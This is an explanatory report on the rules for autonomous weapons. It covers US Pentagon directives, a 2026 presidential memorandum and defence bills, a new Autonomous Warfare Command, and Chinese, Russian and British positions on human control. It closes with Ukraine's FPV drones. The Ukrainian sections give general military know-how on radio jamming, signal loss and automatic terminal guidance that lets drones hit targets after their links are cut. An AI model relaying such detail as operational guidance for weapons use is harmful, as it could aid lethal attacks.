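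The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". An armed robot deep in enemy territory could treat almost any nearby weapon as a threat to itself. It might then fight a tank formation under rules meant for self-defence, which could kill the tanks' crews even though the exemption covers only attacks on equipment.

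Human Rights Watch examined smaller wording changes. The 2012 directive required the department's procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version required them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The 2023 version also dropped a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deletion is consistent with the United States' repeated objections to "control" in international talks. Its practical effect is probably small, since other passages still require protection against unauthorised interference.

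Human Rights Watch also objects to the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers force "against" unintended targets, whereas the old one covered force "resulting in damage" to them. The group fears that the change leaves out unintended harm to civilian infrastructure. But the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which would cover at least the serious cases. Before development begins, reviewers must now check limits on the area of an attack as well as its duration, which the group acknowledges is an improvement.

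### Has any weapon been through the review?

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The directive's main safeguard had therefore gone unused for at least its first six years. Breaking Defense suggests that either no project had met the conditions for a review or the department had waived the requirement for any that did.

The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. At a briefing for campaigners in January 2023, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive but would not comment on individual systems. Outsiders so far cannot tell whether the process has stopped a dangerous weapon, approved several or never been used. Members of Congress may learn more from the yearly report they now require.

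### The tanks that scatter

The definitions are hardest to apply when a target changes after launch. In Just Security, Noah Tan tests them with a case about scattered tanks, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier.

Under the directive, the swarm's classification is clear at launch. The directive lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. A person selected that group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode.

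Then the formation breaks up. If the video link works, an operator can select tanks one by one, and the swarm remains semi-autonomous. The same is probably true if another drone has followed every tank since the commander approved the attack, because each tank is still one that the commander chose.

Without a link or continuous tracking, the swarm has only a search area and a description of the tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so the formation could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If the software attacks any matching tank in that circle, it is no longer attacking a specific target group, because under the directive "a particular model of tank" does not qualify as one. On this reading, the swarm has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. If the Pentagon has approved it only for semi-autonomous use, the commander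 has broken the directive by letting it continue.

The commander has a reasonable reply, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to engage. It also accepts homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch, as long as the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only targets the operator selected. The commander could argue that the search area was chosen for that purpose. This argument is convincing for a lone formation in the desert five minutes after the sighting, but much less so for a wood that other units may have passed through. The directive sets no minimum probability and no maximum age for the sighting, and Tan notes that it also doesn't specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

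Under the rule on time and area, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or consult its operator. But the scattered tanks may still be inside the search area, and the swarm may still have time left, in which case it has broken no limit that its software can check. Only the commander's assumption that the tanks would be together has failed. A careful commander could write that assumption into the mission, for example by telling the drones to attack only if they find at least six tanks within 500 metres of one another. The directive allows "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" of this kind but does not require that one.

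Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify such borderline cases and to address software that plans attacks without being part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, goes further and argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definitions, such software can influence every strike without triggering a review if a person makes the final selection.

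### The order of June 2026

Trump's order appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI across the national security agencies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also follow the memorandum's general policy, which attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

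The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor who can reprogram a drone after a bad strike might satisfy that definition, though not a strict standard of human control over each attack. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it does not mention "human judgment". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops its several layers of review before deployment. Those layers were separate from the directive's senior reviews, but their removal suggests that the White House would welcome a revision that reduces review.

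Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the pace. In a letter described by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), he warned that shorter testing or weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and kill civilians in allied countries. Those countries might then withdraw permission for American bases and overflights. He asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon to make allies withdraw that permission, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He set a deadline of 26 June for answers. NOTUS reported in June that he had not yet received a reply.

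Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued a new directive, so the 2023 version is the latest known text. It is not publicly known whether a revision would keep the two reviews, widen the exemptions or settle a case like the scattered tanks.

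### The defence bills

Congress can write parts of the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but it also keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment and attaches specific requirements to it:

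- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and must receive enough data to do so.
- The weapon must have a means of intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The Pentagon must maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also write the senior review process into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds, responsible for checking that weapons work as expected. It also calls for a study of whether AI causes soldiers to lose essential skills, a problem that Hawley described among Patriot operators.

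The requirement for supervision and termination would go further than the directive, under which officials can approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Its effect is uncertain because jamming can cut the link to the drone. A drone with a termination command has a "means" of termination at launch, but the command is useless once the link fails. Whether an automatic instruction to break off the attack would satisfy the requirement depends on how the Pentagon and its lawyers interpret the law.

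Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that it would effectively override the June memorandum by preventing the removal of people from decisions to kill. That probably overstates its effect, since a law that copies the directive would also copy its permission for autonomous weapons. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

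The House Armed Services Committee approved a less prescriptive bill. It told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. The House passed its bill on 22 July.

Negotiators then combined the two versions, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the result on 8 December. The compromise authorises $1.141 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). As of 9 December it was not yet law. It is unclear whether the compromise keeps the Senate's rules on supervision, termination and records. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on networked autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements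 for uncrewed boats. The Senate's general rules do not appear in the section headings of those parts, but the negotiators may have put them in a later part of the bill.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rules remain unsettled, the Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use far more drones. In a memorandum reported in July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Combatant commands are headquarters that direct forces from several services in operations. Each service will also set up a component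 of the new command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Hegseth compares the longbowmen to cheap, mass-produced drones that can destroy expensive conventional weapons. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft, is its chief operating officer.

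Their timetable comes from a one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). By 4 December the project was to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create robotics career fields. It is due to consult Congress about the command's legal powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin operations by 1 October 2027.

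A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill would have provided it. Liang describes a mandate to create a robotics command, but the committee's own summary refers only to "permitting" one. The memo proposes that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The directive makes the armed services and Special Operations Command responsible for developing and testing weapons, while combatant commanders must use them only as approved. Special Operations Command already develops, tests and uses weapons. If the new command did the same for drones across the armed forces, engineers could learn sooner from soldiers' combat experience, but the people eager to use a weapon would also have more influence over the evidence that it was ready.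 Unless the rewrite changes them, the senior reviews would still provide an outside check on weapons that are not exempt.

### What else slows adoption

The June memorandum presents bureaucracy as a main obstacle to military AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies eight bottlenecks using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and universities.

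Steckler describes several barriers, including slow official procedures, entrenched military culture and a weakened industrial base. The United States lacks alternatives to some Chinese drone components. It would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply chains to use autonomous drones in large numbers. The technology is still limited, and even improved drones need "significant pilot involvement". Steckler expects that a major war with a country such as China would speed up reviews and research but could not quickly produce the missing factories.

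A study based on interviews cannot measure how much delay each barrier causes, but it suggests that a shorter directive alone is unlikely to put many more autonomous drones into service. A central command with its own career fields addresses more of the problems Steckler describes, particularly in training and organisation, though it cannot supply the missing components.

Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He would spend more on test sites and on teams that try to defeat a system before an enemy does. Soldiers avoid using weapons they do not trust, so a force that cuts testing to gain speed may end up with drones that go unused.

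### Whether to loosen the rules or make them law

The best argument for loosening the directive is that it can require more review for a safer weapon than for a riskier one. A supervised Patriot battery is exempt from senior review even in crowded airspace, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. A small drone that hunts tanks in an evacuated area, with an operator watching, needs approval from three top officials twice. Adapting it to new decoys or using it in a different kind of terrain may require both approvals again. The Pentagon could let lower-ranking officials approve narrow, supervised attacks on military vehicles and keep senior review for weapons that target people or operate near civilians. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to its adversaries' new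 weapons.

This argument lacks evidence that the reviews have delayed anything. According to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed a review by 2019, and it has published no example since. Early experiments are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement in an emergency.

Supporters of legislation can argue that the executive branch can easily change its own rules. A single memorandum ordered a rewrite within three months, and one official can waive the reviews without any public notice. Horowitz, although calm about the rewrite, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that sets out the human role in decisions to use force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* likewise called for safeguards in the defence bill.

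The Senate's repository might be more useful than any definition. The Patriot's close calls in 1991 remained anecdotes, but a systematic record of them could have given the Army reason to reconsider its reliance on automatic mode before anyone died. Target-selection records would also help investigators establish whether a swarm had attacked the tanks its commander chose, if the drones sent the data back before exploding.

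Writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute would not make the phrase any clearer, and Congress would find it harder than the Pentagon to correct a mistaken definition. Human Rights Watch thinks neither version of the directive goes far enough. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and it wants the rules to bind agencies such as the CIA, which the directive does not cover. Short of a ban, Congress could pass a law requiring records, incident reports and a means of stopping an attack, and leave the list of exemptions to the directive, which the Pentagon must now review every year.

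## What China, Russia and Britain write about human control

China, Russia and Britain have all endorsed human control of weapons in writing, and none of them proposes to ban every autonomous weapon. An example helps to show what their statements allow. A brigade launches a loitering munition that has no radio link. For an hour it searches a marked area, five kilometres by five, and attacks any armoured vehicle it finds. The brigade has chosen the place, the time and the target category, but nobody has chosen the individual vehicle or can call the drone back, so the human is out of the loop.

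The Chinese and Russian positions come from papers that their diplomats submitted to the United Nations. Britain has submitted such papers too, and has also published rules for its own defence staff. As a result, much more is known about how Britain expects to apply its policy.

### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese armed forces call the next stage of warfare "intelligentized warfare". In their scheme, armies first mechanised, with tanks, aircraft and warships, and then "informatized", with computer networks and precision weapons. In the intelligentized stage, AI helps find targets, plan operations and control uncrewed weapons, and the side whose people and machines make better decisions faster has the advantage. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon.

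The concept expands the role of machines but does not specify which decisions they may make alone. According to a 2020 paper on China and military AI published by the Stanley Center, an American foundation, autonomous engagement is "usually the last option" for weapons that still have a low level of intelligence. That judgment is based on the technology of the time, and the paper predicts that better sensors, algorithms and data will make combat between autonomous weapons commonplace.

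Chinese commanders have reasons both to want autonomous weapons and to distrust them. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, which wants close control over its officers. A drone that carries out headquarters' plan exactly, with no junior officer improvising, could strengthen that control, but one that picks targets while out of contact could weaken it.

### China's five characteristics

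The fullest account of China's position is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China wants states to sort autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which they would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
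- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. A drone that circles over a town, attacks anything warm that moves, teaches itself to recognise new kinds of target and cannot be stopped would meet the whole definition. If the manufacturer added a radio receiver and a stop command, the drone would no longer have the third characteristic, being impossible to stop, and would escape the ban. Yet it would behave exactly as before until somebody sent the command, which may never happen. Freezing its software so that it no longer learns would also exempt it from the ban. The law of war would still forbid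 attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, but it already does that without a new treaty.

China's model is the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently. States may find a narrow ban like this easier to accept than a broad one, and China warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. But China would lose almost nothing by giving up weapons with all five characteristics, because they would be nearly useless to an army. They would not distinguish between targets, would develop beyond their instructions and would endanger the troops who launched them.

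China sets a more demanding standard for acceptable weapons. It writes that they are "always under human control", that people can suspend them at any time, and that they comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Read literally, this is stricter than American policy, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. But China weakens the standard by letting each country decide how to implement it. It asks for thorough training and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, but it does not specify how much interaction is necessary or require records of what a weapon did.

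A weapon with three or four of the five characteristics may fit neither category. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis published at the US Army's academy at West Point, China would allow autonomy in any weapon that lacks at least one of the five, as long as human involvement is "appropriate". On that reading, whether China would allow such a weapon depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate", which the 2022 paper does not define.

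China has also changed how it uses the definition. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post that quotes a journal article, dates the five features to 2018, when China offered them as a definition of all lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 China used them to define only the unacceptable kind. This was a step forward, because the earlier definition excluded any drone with a stop command, whereas the later scheme calls for regulating such drones.

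### Russia's case for existing law

In a paper for the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Russia (2024) maintained that existing international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need adapting to them. It had earlier dismissed "meaningful human control" as generally not relevant to the law and likely to politicise the discussion.

Russia supports some form of human control. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, it wrote that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to change how a weapon operates, including by switching it off. It repeated the point in 2025 for military AI in general. Russia does not specify that a person must run the upper-level system, so its wording would allow one program to supervise another with no person watching either.

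Russia also holds that each state may choose its own forms of control and that these can include "means other than direct control". The first means it lists is greater reliability and fault tolerance, so building a weapon well counts as a way of controlling it. The Patriot shootdowns showed that reliability matters, but a reliable weapon will also carry out a poor instruction. If the brigade's drone is looking for armoured vehicles and an armoured ambulance drives into the area, a drone that works exactly as designed may attack the ambulance.

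Russia is more definite about responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains that Russia considers the commander or official who assigns a mission and orders its execution accountable under the law of war. In its 2025 submission, Russia adds that people exercise control on the basis of all the information available when they decide to use force. If that decision is made at launch, a commander who launched a drone at noon with good information might have a defence if it struck a vehicle 50 minutes later that nobody had seen at noon.

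Russia (2018) also argued that military systems already in use, however autonomous, should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. Its reason was that automation makes these systems effective in changing conditions while keeping them selective enough to comply with the law. A state that accepted this argument could exempt much of its arsenal before negotiations over definitions began.

There is a reasonable argument for relying on existing law, because it already binds armed forces and covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, while states have argued for years over what "meaningful" human control means. But lawyers disagree about what existing law requires. For example, the ICRC and Sari disagree over whether a commander can complete the legal checks before launch. Russia's papers permit and forbid only what existing law does, so they do not resolve this dispute.

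### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy dates from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

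Under the second option, an officer may meet the policy's entire requirement for human involvement before the weapon is launched. The ministry argues that constant supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, citing a warship that may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. As with the Patriot, the argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, but the policy does not limit control by preset parameters to defensive weapons.

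Britain forbids weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. Its Ministry of Defence states that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United Kingdom defined these as weapons that operate without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The promise is close to circular, because Britain decides case by case what involvement is appropriate. A drone that chooses its own targets within limits set by an officer need not count as fully autonomous.

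In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's recognition that there was a line machines should not cross, but complained that the position lacked detail. Drone Wars UK, a research and campaign group, called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. The ministry's ethics panel, whose members included Article 36's managing director, took no part in writing the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

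Some vagueness in the British phrase is as defensible as in the American standard, but officers still have to apply it. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked what operational guidance officers would receive on which weapons and uses were acceptable (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

### JSP 936

Two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence published more detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, contains instructions for the whole of British defence. JSP 936 covers AI in everything from personnel software to weapons. It bases policy on "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, and people are to exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement.

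Britain's JSP 936 does not list permitted or prohibited weapons. The Ministry of Defence reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, so the same concept can pass or fail according to its design and use. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team can find an acceptable way.

The team developing the brigade's loitering munition would first have to define the conditions in which its software is meant to work and explain them to operators. The team would have to set limits on the drone's behaviour, such as where or when it can operate or what functions it can perform. For each agreed use, the team would have to state where people are involved and who is accountable, and check this again if the use changed. It would also have to show how the drone responds to reasonably foreseeable inputs it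 wasn't designed for, perhaps a tractor towing farm machinery or an inflatable decoy.

The team then rates the ethical risk by impact and likelihood. The highest-risk cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The lowest-risk cases stay with the part of the ministry responsible for the project. The ministry gives AI in weapons special attention, and it requires staff to withdraw any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

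The rating makes it easy to underestimate the danger, because the team must score the risk that remains if its safeguards "are in place and working as intended". A virtual fence around the search area might lower the drone's rating, so that someone less senior could approve it. But if the drone relies on satellite navigation to find the fence, the enemy can jam the signal. The team should account for jamming in its analysis of threats and failures, but the rating still assumes that the safeguards work.

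JSP 936 acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system in terms people can understand. The ministry relies instead on testing to establish the system's overall performance and risk. Test results may be enough to decide whether to buy a drone, but they are less useful to an investigator who needs to know why it hit a particular lorry.

A covering note calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on progress. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These appointments do not show whether anyone has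 changed or stopped a weapon. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in a second part of JSP 936 that is not available to the general public. The ministry promised to review the rules at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026.

### A British debate about removing the human

In May 2026 Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that there must be a human in the loop, but that the country must also be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* presented this as a challenge to the principle that humans should always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) also reported that officials were considering lifting such a requirement.

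The 2022 policy never contained that requirement. It calls for human involvement, which an officer can provide by setting a weapon's parameters rather than picking each target. Carns said his views were consistent with policy, and the wording supports him. He also told the Financial Times that some existing British missiles can fly forward, identify targets and strike them. His proposal was therefore less of a break with policy or practice than the headlines suggested, though it might lead to much wider use of such weapons.

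In February 2026 the British government began reviewing the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous military systems. The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. In August Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military software on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, and warn that rapid investment without them could make the country less secure.

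A less noticeable change may come from the Digital Targeting Web, a £1 billion project to connect the armed forces' sensors, commanders and weapons. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as decision support for human operators. In one hypothetical example, a radar detects a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and software matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The UK Ministry of Defence's brief to industry, *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed. It also asks for audit trails that nobody can alter, which would help investigators. People can still approve each attack in a system like this, but once everything else happens in seconds, their approval becomes the slowest step, and commanders will be tempted to replace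 it with settings chosen in advance.

### The drone without a radio link

The answers below use the Chinese, Russian and British documents to assess whether the brigade's drone may attack any armoured vehicle in its marked area. They also cover two variations on that drone.

| Drone | China | Russia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks any armoured vehicle in the area; an operator can stop it at any time | Acceptable if its use is lawful | Permitted if its use is lawful | Permitted if supervision and limits suit the setting |
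| Attacks any armoured vehicle in the area; no radio link | Not covered by the proposed ban, but not clearly acceptable | Left to the state that uses it | Permitted if the preset limits give enough control |
| Attacks anything that moves, with civilians present; no radio link | Not covered by the proposed ban unless it also "evolves"; existing law forbids it | Existing law forbids it | Forbidden |

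Britain comes closest to saying plainly that the drone would be acceptable in the right setting. JSP 936 describes limits on place, time and target like the ones set for this drone. A one-hour search over 25 square kilometres of evacuated farmland may be acceptable, but the ministry gives no figures for how large an area, how long a search or how close a village would make it unacceptable. Officials decide that for each weapon, and the public may never learn what they decided.

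Russia's position may allow this drone, even though neither an operator nor an outside system can reach it by radio. Russia says an operator or higher-level system should be able to intervene, but the higher-level system might be on board, for example a program that disarms the warhead if the drone leaves its area. Russia also accepts indirect control and lets each state choose the method, so in practice it has reserved the decision for itself.

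The drone fits neither of China's two categories. It fails the test for an acceptable weapon, which requires that humans be able to suspend it at any time. But it also lacks at least two characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, because it attacks only armoured vehicles and its software does not learn in flight. A timer that ends the search after an hour makes the drone even harder to classify, because China does not explain whether "termination" has to be a human decision. China also asks states to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people, but it sets no separate rules for either, and the distinction is hard to apply to armoured vehicles because they usually have people inside.

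### How far to trust published doctrine

JSP 936 is the best guide to practice among these documents because it assigns duties to named officials and requires each major organisation to send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. However, the published version omits references to internal policy, and outsiders cannot see which weapons the ministry has approved. The Chinese and Russian papers are weaker evidence of practice because the two governments wrote them to influence negotiations. The orders and manuals that Chinese and Russian drone operators follow may be stricter or looser than anything their diplomats have submitted.

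The exceptions in such documents are probably more informative than the promises, because a government gains goodwill by endorsing human control but has little reason to insist on an exception it does not expect to need. Anyone trying to anticipate the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which Cole and Wilkinson describe as fully autonomous, would have learned more from Russia's insistence on "means other than direct control" than from its support for human control. Britain's pledge to have no fully autonomous weapons might lead a reader to think that a person picks every target, but the clause about operational parameters allows for the missiles that Carns described. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its papers cannot be compared with a recent combat record.

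## Ukraine's drones that finish the attack by themselves

Ukraine has published far less about human control than Britain has, but its forces have used many more drones. Ukrainian companies built about 2 million drones in 2024. More than 1.5 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. Many carry explosives and crash into their target. These figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

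On some Ukrainian drones, software completes the attack after the pilot has chosen a target. According to one Ukrainian manufacturer, drones near Bakhmut have also chosen targets themselves. Much of the interest in both capabilities is a response to jamming.

### How a pilot loses a drone near its target

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one to receive the pilot's commands and one to send back video. A jammer drowns out these links by broadcasting strong signals on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas.

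A portable jammer can overpower the pilot's transmitter because the jammer is much closer to the drone. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (10,000 ÷ 200)² = 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but they have to overcome this large difference in signal strength. The pilot may keep receiving video for a while after the drone stops responding to commands.

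Enemy jamming is not the only problem pilots face. Hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones. The pilots Bondar interviewed also had to cope with signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers towards its position on the screen may miss it.

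### How terminal guidance completes the approach

The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems for terminal guidance. Before a mission, the operator enters a PIN to activate its targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use that function. The pilot then flies the drone towards the target area by hand. If the display shows heavy interference, the pilot can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

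Near the target, the pilot searches the video using an enlarged view in the corner of the screen. After identifying the target by eye, the pilot locks on, and the software flies the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

A company called The Fourth Law sells a similar module for about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The equipment fits on common FPV drones, and soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

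Automatic final guidance works against a portable jammer because the pilot can lock on to the target from outside the jammer's range. Target-recognition software once worked at about 300 metres, the edge of a typical jammer's range, but by 2025 it averaged 1 kilometre in combat. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. A jammer with a radius of 200 to 300 metres would cut the link for only the final 7 to 11 seconds. Until then, the pilot could still break off the attack if the module allows it. Wide-area jamming is harder to beat because the pilot may lose the video before finding a target to lock on to.

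A drone used this way remains a semi-autonomous weapon. For a few seconds the pilot cannot stop the attack, but the drone is more likely to hit the target the pilot chose. Without this guidance, a jammed drone may crash somewhere else with its explosives on board. The main risk is that the situation changes after the link fails, for instance if a soldier climbs out of the vehicle to surrender.

Ukraine's long-range drones can instead rely on a person for the end of the attack. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual. One operator told CSIS that he receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the flight minute by minute. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. People therefore exercise control through days or months of analysis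 before the strike and again in its last moments, while software handles much of the flight in between.

### Who measured the success rates

The figures most often cited for terminal guidance also come from Bondar's study. She reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, based on interviews in which several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. She does not describe a trial, a count of missions or a common definition of success, and some interviewees worked for companies that sell these systems.

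Front-line operators also said in the study that, without guidance, missions with small, cheap FPV drones mostly succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. For a pilot who already hits half the time, guidance that raised the rate to 80% would be a much smaller improvement than the headline comparison suggests. The study's summary that guidance makes success "three to four times more likely" fits only the top of its starting range, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

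A fair test would compare similar crews with and without guidance, attacking the same kinds of targets under similar jamming. Otherwise, units might save their guided drones for clear views of large vehicles, which would make the software look better than it is. The test would also need to define a hit, because operators told Bondar that guided drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which is usually enough to hit a tank but not necessarily to destroy it.

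Guidance still plausibly helps a great deal, because signal delay and jamming cause many failures. It removes the delay and lets the drone continue through jamming. But the exact rates are best treated as a shared estimate by people who use, buy or sell the equipment.

### Why even a modest improvement pays

If each drone has the same chance of success, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. These are the results for the rates that Bondar reports:

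| Type of mission | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, low estimate | 10% | 10 |
| Without guidance, high estimate | 20% | 5 |
| Very skilled pilot without guidance | 50% | 2 |
| With guidance, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 |
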